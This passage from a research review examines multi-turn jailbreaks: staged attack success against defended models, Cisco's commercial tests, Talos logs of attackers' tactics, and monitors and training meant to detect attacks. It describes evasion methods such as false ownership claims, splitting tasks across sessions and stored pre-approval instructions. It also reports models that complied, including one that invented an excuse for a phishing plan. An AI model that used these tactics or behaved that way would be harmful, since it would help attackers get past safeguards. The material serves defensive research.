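| Defence | Best automated attack, % | At least one of six automated attacks, % | Human testers, % |
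|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

The testers succeeded on more than 70 per cent of the goals against three of the defences. LAT had resisted all six automated attacks on 90 per cent of the goals, and Cygnet's developers had reported no successful attacks in their own tests. DERTA was already weak, since at least one automated attack had worked on 68 per cent of the goals.

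The gap between the testers and the six automated attacks may not be due only to the number of turns. The automated attacks all used a single message, while the testers could send several, read each reply and change tactics, adjust how random the model's replies were, and in some cases hand the goal to a colleague. Li, Han and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison.

The result for RR gives a rough idea of how much success depended on having a human attacker. RR is a form of the circuit-breaker training that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, also on Llama-3-8B. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2 per cent of attempts in their study, while the human testers achieved 51.7 per cent of their goals against RR. Software that escalated gradually did about as well as people who could use any tactic, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the first counts attempts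 at ten goals and the second counts 240 goals.

Successful conversations took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. RR resisted the most attacks, but successful attacks on it took less time than those on LAT or Cygnet. These averages exclude failed attempts, so they don't measure how long an attacker should expect to spend on a goal.

### How many conversations followed the three stages

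The team published 537 successful conversations after removing sensitive material. They contain 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. Testers labelled each conversation with the tactic they considered dominant. The label closest to a staged attack covers conversations in which each message looks innocent but together they add up to something the model should refuse.

A chart in the paper sorts all 685 successes on the 240 goals by tactic. About 149 (22 per cent) appear to have this step-by-step label. Direct requests account for about 228 (33 per cent) and disguised wording for about 164 (24 per cent).

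About a fifth is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the staged share. The true share could be higher, because conversations could combine several tactics, and some with other labels may also have had a priming or ambiguity stage. It could be lower, because the step-by-step label would also fit a request that someone had split into pieces without priming.

At least three-quarters of the direct-request conversations must have had more than one turn, because only about 8 per cent of the successes took a single turn. The earlier turns may have prepared the model, or they may have been failed attempts. Sending each final message on its own, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did with their scripts, would have helped to distinguish these cases. Li, Han and colleagues suggest condensing the conversations into single messages as future work.

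The mix of tactics also varied with the defence. Against DERTA, the weakest of the four, direct requests made up 53 per cent of the successes and step-by-step conversations 13 per cent. Against the other three, each tactic made up about a quarter. The testers may have turned to gradual approaches when direct ones failed. That would fit the idea that staging matters most when a model reliably refuses a plain request.

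However, these shares cannot show which tactic works best, because the published figures do not include the number of failed attempts with each tactic. Suppose members of the film club try 300 times to get the bot to reveal the ending and succeed 100 times, 25 by staged conversation and 75 by direct request.

| Invented case | Staged attempts | Staged success rate | Direct attempts | Direct success rate |
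|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members try staging | 50 | 50% | 250 | 30% |
| Most members try staging | 200 | 12.5% | 100 | 75% |

Staged conversations would make up a quarter of the collected successes in both cases, even though staging is the better tactic in one case and much worse in the other.

### Cisco's tests of commercial models

The hardened Llama models date from 2024, and few people use them. In July 2026, the press reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had got past the safeguards of the most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. This account comes from The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from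 a sufficiently persistent user.

That description resembles a staged attack, but The Next Web does not explain how the researchers judged success, and it includes no response to the test from the three companies. It gives success rates of 8 to 88 per cent across 15 models, but these probably come from a broader Cisco report published in May, which covers the same number of models from the same five developers and gives the same range. If so, they are not success rates for the five-turn test. The 88 per cent rate was for an xAI model, not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

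Conley and Chang's May report in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) is more informative. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows nine of the 15 models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 12 to 16 per cent of the time on the other six (four Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4).

| Model | Single-turn success, % | Multi-turn success, % | Difference, points |
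|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 | −26.2 |

The differences do not measure what the earlier turns contributed, because the single prompts were already adversarial and used different strategies from the multi-turn attacks. Many of the single prompts used well-known tricks such as impersonation and paraphrase, so Amazon's three Nova models may have been weak against those tricks rather than especially resistant to multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative, not causal.

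The rates also use a different unit, the share of attacks that succeed rather than the share of goals achieved. Conversations contain nearly five attacks on average, but extra attempts do not automatically raise a rate calculated per attack. The two researchers took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. They do not specify the mix of human and automated labelling, referring instead to Cisco's wider methodology. This gap matters because the judges' strictness changed the results so much in MT-JailBench.

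Even so, Cisco's results partly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a different judge. Zhang and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded on 63 per cent of goals with Gemini 3 Pro and 21 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Cisco's rates for the same models were 73 and 14 per cent. The large gap between the two models is therefore unlikely to be due to one team's judge or prompts.

Cisco also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Averaged over the 15 models, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate, at 20.0 per cent, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that gradual escalation is the most effective multi-turn strategy. The stages may still help, because a role-play conversation can also begin with harmless turns and approach its goal slowly. Each strategy label covers a whole conversation, so these results can't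 be used to measure the effect of each part.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 43 per cent of the time with reasoning switched on and 88 per cent with it off. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the report, but it varies the model's settings rather than the conversation.

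### How newer Claude models compare

Cisco tested models through developers' interfaces, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product may add. Developers have since released newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in its own multi-turn tests, although some replies were longer and more detailed than they should have been. A judge that only checks for a refusal could miss such partial failures.

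In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. It did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on harmful requests in a single message, so single-turn and multi-turn safety again did not change together. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it handled both kinds of request better.

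These results compare one company's models with each other, so they do not give a success rate that can be compared with Cisco's. They suggest that multi-turn resistance stayed roughly steady from one Claude model to the next during the summer of 2026. They also show why results for a bare model can differ from what users encounter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the company's two newest models as the same underlying system. Fable, the version open to everyone, has additional safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so an attacker might get the underlying model to comply and still fail against the product.

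### Logs from attackers' computers

Testers work towards goals that someone else has set. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, examines what attackers do for their own purposes, using prompt logs from AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos collected these logs, which the tools had left on the attackers' machines.

Simple techniques were usually enough for the attackers. Many claimed to own the equipment involved, or described the work as a security competition or a search for bugs, and the models often accepted this without verification. Others split a project across several sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose.

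Neither tactic is a staged attack. A claim of ownership can come in the first message, and it works by misleading the model about what the user is entitled to do. Splitting a project across sessions is almost the opposite of staging, because each session starts with a new history. A film-club member could do something similar by asking about each of the last five scenes in a separate chat and putting the answers together. The organisation and accumulation hypotheses are both about what builds up within one conversation, so neither explains this success. A defence would need to monitor across sessions.

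Some attackers carried text from one session to the next. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fraud operator who stored an instruction to treat every target as approved in advance, and this instruction shaped every later session. Like a priming stage, such text affects the model before the first request, but it explicitly grants permission, whereas priming turns are harmless questions.

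Two of the cases Cisco Talos describes give the order of events clearly enough to compare with the experiments. In one, a user asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test his own defences. After some discussion the model built it. The model objected more and more strongly as later messages revealed more about the real purpose, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Here the growing history made the model more cautious. A judge that looked only at the last reply would have recorded a refusal.

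In the other case, a model helping with a bulk-mail operation at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the recipients were already his customers. The model dropped its objection and made up an explanation for evidence that contradicted him. In most of the experiments described earlier, a refusal in the history made later compliance less likely. The objection did not have that effect here, perhaps because the user answered it with a new factual claim instead of repeating the request.

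At least one newer model still has this weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

The logs are good evidence that simple deception and divided tasks succeed in practice, but poor evidence of how common staged attacks are. They come from attackers who carelessly left records where researchers could find them. The tools were also built for programming, where splitting work into files and sessions is normal, and someone using a general chatbot has less reason to work that way. An attacker who gave up after one refusal, or moved to a model with no safeguards, as one of these attackers did, would leave little trace of what had failed.

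The logs also cannot show which earlier message, if any, led the model to comply. Suppose a model complies after a false claim of ownership and ten ordinary technical questions. The claim may have persuaded it, the questions may have made it more likely to comply, or it might have answered the request if asked at the start. Talos could read the conversation but could not observe how it would have gone without the claim.

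### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to get past them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model may correctly direct a user in distress to a helpline at first, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages.

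OpenAI's observation may be correct about long conversations without length itself being the cause, so it may not support the accumulation hypothesis. Although no attacker arranged the turns, a conversation can move gradually towards a dangerous subject without anyone planning it, and each unsuitable reply then becomes part of the history. In the conversations that Johnson and Huo analysed, length made no detectable difference to the next reply once they had accounted for the content of the earlier messages.

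OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that replies falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less frequent across a range of mental-health subjects. The company also said the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

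The meaning of that last figure depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 5 per cent of conversations contain a failure, a user will rarely see one. If each reply independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing, a conversation with 50 replies has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. OpenAI also cautions that its tests are deliberately hard, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

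OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update that is more directly relevant to the ambiguity stage. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret ambiguous requests in light of earlier warning signs. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases involving harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 40 to 90 per cent.

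Conversation history can make a request look like a natural next step, but it can also reveal what the user wants. The direction of the change indicates that training can affect which influence is stronger. Kumarappan and Mujoo saw a similar effect on two GPT models, where conversation history lowered the success of offensive requests. The new training is less certain to help against a staged attack, because a person in distress may give warning signs early on, whereas an attacker chooses opening questions that give none. OpenAI has so far applied the method only to self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore other fields.

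Companies that run chatbots are in the best position to turn such records into experiments, because they can see failed attempts as well as successful ones. With suitable privacy protections, they could take conversations that ended in an unsafe reply, remove or replace some of the earlier turns, and have the model answer the last message again. They would also need to rerun each conversation unchanged, because replies are partly random and some conversations would end safely the second time even with nothing removed. Without that comparison, almost any removed turn could appear to have caused the unsafe reply.

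## What detection and training trials show about each stage

Testing a defence can also be an experiment on the stages. Suppose a monitor for the film-club bot reads only the opening turns of each conversation. If it stops most attempts to get the ending and doesn't block other members, those turns must contain a usable signal. The second condition matters because a monitor that blocked every conversation would stop every attempt without detecting anything.

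The opening questions may do a lot to make the bot comply even if they look exactly like an innocent member's questions, so a monitor's failure to detect a signal in them doesn't show that they have no effect. Another method might also detect a signal in the same text.

### Why priming is hard to police

Priming turns are harmless in themselves, so a monitor that watches them has only weak evidence, and attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations:

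- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The detector therefore flags about 111 innocent users for every attacker. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about nine ordinary conversations in 100,000. Checking every message produces more false alarms. If each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the monitor will flag nearly 10 per cent of ordinary ten-turn conversations.

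A detector that reads only priming turns is unlikely to catch close to 90 per cent of attacks. Miah and colleagues trained a model to detect signs of manipulation before each reply, and it detected at least one in only 4 per cent of the opening turns of attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in a million conversations are attacks and that the model also flags one ordinary opening in a thousand. It would then flag four attackers and about 1,000 innocent users.

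By the seventh turn, the model had found such signs in 85 per cent of attacks. It answered 97 per cent of opening turns normally and declined 76 per cent of seventh turns. This suggests that the usable signal appears in the ambiguity stage or at the final request. However, turn numbers are only a rough guide to the stages. Attacks that last seven turns have also probably failed earlier, and an attacker who has been refused several times may write blunter messages.

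### Where intent becomes visible

Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of monitoring. A turn-level monitor checks the current message, the reply or both, with little or no earlier context. A session-level monitor reads the whole conversation, and a cross-session monitor links several conversations and reads them together.

When a film-club member asks the bot to continue its summary, a turn-level check of that message finds nothing wrong. A session-level monitor can detect that the member's questions have been getting closer to the last scene. If the member spreads the questions over separate chats, only a cross-session monitor can detect the pattern, and it must first identify which chats belong together.

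Li and colleagues conclude that gradual escalation usually becomes visible at the session level, and that turn-level safeguards are "structurally insufficient". They infer this from how the attacks work, since their experiments measured attack success and not detection. The argument is most convincing for monitors that read only the user's messages. A turn-level monitor that reads replies can catch one that reveals the ending, even if the request looked innocent. It would still miss an ending that the bot revealed in pieces over several replies.

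Li and colleagues suggest that a session-level monitor could update its risk estimate after each turn and trigger closer review when the estimate crosses a threshold, so it can act before the conversation ends. They add that tests should measure how early and how consistently the monitor acts, as well as whether it detects the attack.

Single-message tests can also mislead about which subjects need this kind of monitoring. *MultiBreak* found its largest multi-turn advantage, 44.8 points, among the five types of harm where single messages had succeeded least, though choosing the types that way makes a large gap more likely. A smaller test in the same paper used 50 new goals from another dataset.

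| Model | Original single message, % | 2–6 turns, % | 7–10 turns, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The multi-turn versions succeeded more often on all three models, but only by 3 to 13 points, and the longest conversations were not consistently the most successful. With 50 goals, some of these differences could be due to chance. Single-message tests seem to understate a model's vulnerability, but by much less than the 44.8-point figure suggests.

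### Detecting attacks from gradients

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested whether a detector built for single messages still works when an attacker spreads the intent over several turns. The detector, GradSafe, uses gradients, which show how a model's internal parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. It pairs the user's text with a short word of agreement and calculates the gradient for a small set of parameters related to safety. It then compares the result with the average gradient for known unsafe prompts:

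score = cos(g, g_unsafe).

A high score means the text affects the model much as an unsafe prompt would, and the system can block the text before the model replies.

To apply the detector to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also scored all the user's messages together. They did not give the detector the model's replies. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the human attacks were the 537 published conversations from the study with Scale AI. The harmless set was 2,000 real chatbot conversations of similar lengths.

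The table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from ordinary conversations, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Scoring one message at a time worked best on the human attacks, so most of the signal was probably in one or two revealing messages and not in the build-up. Sheta and colleagues suggest that scoring harmless messages together with a revealing one dilutes the signal. Even the best version was far from practical. It caught 51 per cent of the attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct.

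On Crescendo, the detector did no better than chance with single messages and worse than chance with longer runs. It rated the user's messages in these attacks as more harmless than those in ordinary conversations. Length may explain part of this, because the successful Crescendo conversations averaged about three user messages, while most of the ordinary ones had at least four and so had more chances to produce a high score. But the score for all messages together, which doesn't benefit from extra chances, was also low. Neither the build-up nor the final request gave this detector a usable signal.

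The signal may have been in the model's replies, since Sheta and colleagues point out that in a successful Crescendo attack, the model is usually the first to write the unsafe content. This may also be why Husieva and Alvarez found the opposite effect of context, with harmful conversations becoming easier to distinguish as the history grew. Their history included the model's replies, and they used internal vectors instead of gradients.

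The choice of harmless conversations made an even larger difference than the number of messages. The three-message version reached an AUROC of 0.98 when tested against 183 harmless chats that an AI model had written on subjects such as cooking and travel. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9 per cent of these artificial chats flagged 91 per cent of the real ones. A few of the real conversations did contain jailbreak attempts, so not all of those alarms were false, but a detector with that threshold would be unusable. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector works in practice if the harmless test conversations were artificial.

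The results also varied by model. On Qwen2.5-7B, every version scored between 0.55 and 0.59, and scoring all the messages together worked best, so dilution is not a general rule. Sheta and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the score and tried to keep it low.

### A running score for each conversation

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that checks messages, history and replies, and then removed its parts one at a time. It needs no extra training. One component rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk. Another reads the whole history and labels it safe or unsafe, and a third judges whether the model's reply could help someone cause harm. A fourth combines the results:

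F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × W.

R is the rating of the current message, and W is the combined warning from the history and the reply at the previous turn. The history counts fully when the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it is plainly dangerous (R = 5). The system answers normally if F is at most 2, adds safety instructions if F is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses if F is above 3.5.

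Suppose the film-club bot rates a request to continue its summary at 2. With no earlier warning, F is 2 and the bot answers. If earlier questions have produced a warning of 2.5, F is 2 + 0.75 × 2.5, or about 3.9, and the bot refuses. The system also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns in a row. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested the defence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. The defence cut the attacks' success rates from 73–100 per cent to 0.2–4 per cent. The table shows how often X-Teaming succeeded against Llama-3-8B when they removed parts of the defence.

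| Version of the defence | Attack success, % |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.6 |
| No permanent refusal | 5.2 |
| No check on replies | 17.1 |
| No check on the current message | 25.4 |
| No check on history | 26.1 |
| No check on replies or history | 33.3 |
| No defence | 86.7 |

The check on the current message, together with the permanent refusal, lowered success by 53 points. Adding the history check lowered it by another 16 points, adding the reply check instead lowered it by another 7, and adding both lowered it by another 32. The combined reduction was larger than the sum of the separate ones, so the history and the replies carried partly complementary signals. The large effect of the message check suggests that many of X-Teaming's messages looked suspicious on their own. A more careful priming stage might make that check less effective.

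The first refusal usually came early. On Qwen, 18 per cent of the attacks the system detected triggered a refusal at the first turn and 56 per cent at the second. On Llama, the figures were 29 and 62 per cent. These early refusals could mean that the ambiguity stage had already begun by the second turn, or that the system was very cautious. Testing it on harmless conversations that approached a sensitive subject in the same way would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

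Ma and colleagues used XSTest, a set of single questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, to measure the effect on ordinary users. The refusal rate rose by 2.8 points on both models, to 12.4 per cent on Qwen and 18.8 on Llama. But a single-question test cannot measure how permanent refusal affects longer conversations. If the system wrongly refused 1 per cent of ordinary messages, 18 per cent of twenty-turn conversations would end in permanent refusal. The checks took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, using one consumer graphics card.

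The order of the earlier turns mattered little for detection. When Ma and colleagues shuffled them before the history check, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent on Qwen and from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent on Llama. A monitor can recognise the attack mostly from what the conversation contains, even though the attacker may need a careful order to get the model to comply.

Both attacks adapt to the model's replies, and some attackers recovered after being refused, which is why the permanent refusal helped. But neither attack was designed to exploit this defence. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed to do so, or one that escalates more slowly over a longer conversation, could be more successful.

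### Filters and training that use whole dialogues

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat a conversation as a moving system that a controller must keep within safe limits. Their filter converts each message into a vector, and a small neural network updates a summary of the conversation after every turn:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

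Here uₖ is the vector for the user's message at turn k, and xₖ is the updated summary. Before the message reaches the chat model, another network uses the previous summary to calculate a safety score:

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = p(unsafe) − p(most likely safe label).

The filter blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold at or slightly below zero. In theory, a conversation that starts within the safe region will stay there, but only if the networks model the conversation accurately and the training attacks included the worst messages a user could send.

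The filter can act at any stage, but in one published example it acted only at the final request. The score stayed below the threshold of zero through five preparatory questions and reached 0.0002 at the sixth message. It had come within about 0.001 of zero at the third question, so a slightly stricter threshold would have stopped the conversation there, but would probably also have blocked more innocent users.

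| Model | ActorAttack success, without → with filter, % | Crescendo success, without → with filter, % | Harmless XSTest questions refused, without → with filter, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 23.5 | 7.8 → 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| o1 | 51.0 → 9.0 | 44.5 → 28.0 | 3.9 → 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 5.2 → 7.4 |

The filter cut the success of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, by at least 80 per cent, but cut Crescendo's by only 37 to 58 per cent. Crescendo's gradual escalation was again harder to detect from the user's side of the conversation. These were standard attacks, not designed to evade the filter.

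Miah and colleagues trained the chat model itself. They split 4,000 attack conversations into one example per turn, so the model could learn to answer the harmless early turns and decline the later ones. A second round of training rewarded it for judging the risk correctly, identifying signs of manipulation and responding suitably. Every batch in that round included harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, so refusing too often would also lower the reward.

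They then compared their model, TRACE, with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using seven attacks and 120 goals. The other defences included Hu and colleagues' filter and a version of Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, adapted to multi-turn conversations. A third, STAIR, trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, but does not specifically teach it to follow a conversation.

| Defence | Crescendo success, % | Foot-In-The-Door success, % | Average success of seven attacks, % | Harmless requests answered, % |
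|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted | 49.1 | 25.8 | 55.1 | 90.3 |
| Hu and colleagues' filter | 60.0 | 74.2 | 50.6 | 87.5 |
| STAIR | 10.0 | 24.2 | 31.4 | 53.1 |
| TRACE | 14.2 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 93.3 |

STAIR stopped more Crescendo attacks than TRACE did, but it fully answered only about half of the harmless requests. It may have stopped the attacks by refusing anything that sounded sensitive, so its result on Crescendo is weak evidence that it recognised them. TRACE answered as many harmless requests as the undefended model, which is better evidence that it distinguished attacks from innocent requests. However, the harmless requests were single prompts, and the same result might not hold for long innocent conversations.

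TRACE also worked on Foot-In-The-Door, which was not in its training data, and the same training lowered average attack success on Qwen3-8B from 77 to 14 per cent. Miah and colleagues changed the training examples, the written reasoning and the rewards together, so these results cannot show how much each contributed. They also don't show how much the model relied on each stage of the conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* provides more direct evidence about the middle turns, since training on risky intermediate turns as well as the final one lowered attack success more than training without them. A model therefore seems able to learn to act on something in the ambiguity stage.

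TRACE gave less protection when the attack could retry. Against an automated attack that uses single messages, Llama with TRACE failed on 12 per cent of goals within three attempts and 38 per cent within ten, compared with 68 and 91 per cent for the undefended model. The attacks in these tests could respond to refusals but had no information about how the defence worked. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knew which signs the model checks for might word messages to avoid them, or try to manipulate its written reasoning.

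### Stopping early or judging the reply

Continuation framing can keep restricted content out of the user's messages, but the model cannot provide that content without putting it in a reply. A check on replies therefore has stronger evidence than a check on opening questions, and it can leave users free to discuss sensitive subjects. The results for Crescendo favour checking replies. When Llama Guard 3 was given only the user's messages, its AUROC on successful attacks was just 0.14 to 0.19. Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing replies, which the classifier was designed to read as well.

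The check has to come before the user sees the reply, but in THRD it comes afterwards and affects only the next turn. Ma and colleagues chose this design because one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, and because checking every reply before delivery would take more computation. The design would not protect the film club if a single reply gave away the whole ending.

Waiting for an obviously harmful reply can also be too late, because earlier replies may already have supplied most of the content, as happened with the network-flooding tool in the Talos logs. *One Turn Too Late* proposes that the system step in at the first turn where the planned reply, combined with everything already delivered, would be enough to enable harm. For the film-club bot, this might be a reply that names the culprit's job, if earlier replies have shown that only one character has that job. This rule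 requires a session-level monitor that reads replies, and someone still has to decide how much information is "enough".

Intervening earlier makes more sense when a model can act as well as talk. Sheta and colleagues note that an agent's reply may immediately run code, write files or call another service, and a later check cannot always undo the result. Even then, the system could check each action just before carrying it out, when its purpose is clearer than in the opening turns.

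A system can also combine both approaches. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes three checks before the model replies, covering the user's intent, the context and the consistency of the conversation, and a fourth on the reply itself. Any one of them can block the exchange, so each added check may catch attacks the others miss but may also block harmless messages. If each check independently blocked 1 per cent of ordinary messages, the four together would block about 4 per cent.

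Requiring two checks to agree has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 90 attacks and 9,999 ordinary conversations in a million. Suppose it sends all of these to a slower check that reads the replies, instead of blocking them. If the second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the detector's, it will flag 81 of the attacks and about 100 of the ordinary conversations. About 45 per cent of the final alarms will then be correct, up from 0.9 per cent, but the system will miss nine more attacks. The slower check has to run on only about 1 per cent of conversations.

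A weak early signal can therefore help decide where to look more closely, even if it is far too unreliable to justify a refusal. The real gain would be smaller than in this calculation, because the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example, a crime novelist whose questions trigger the first check may well receive replies that trigger the second.
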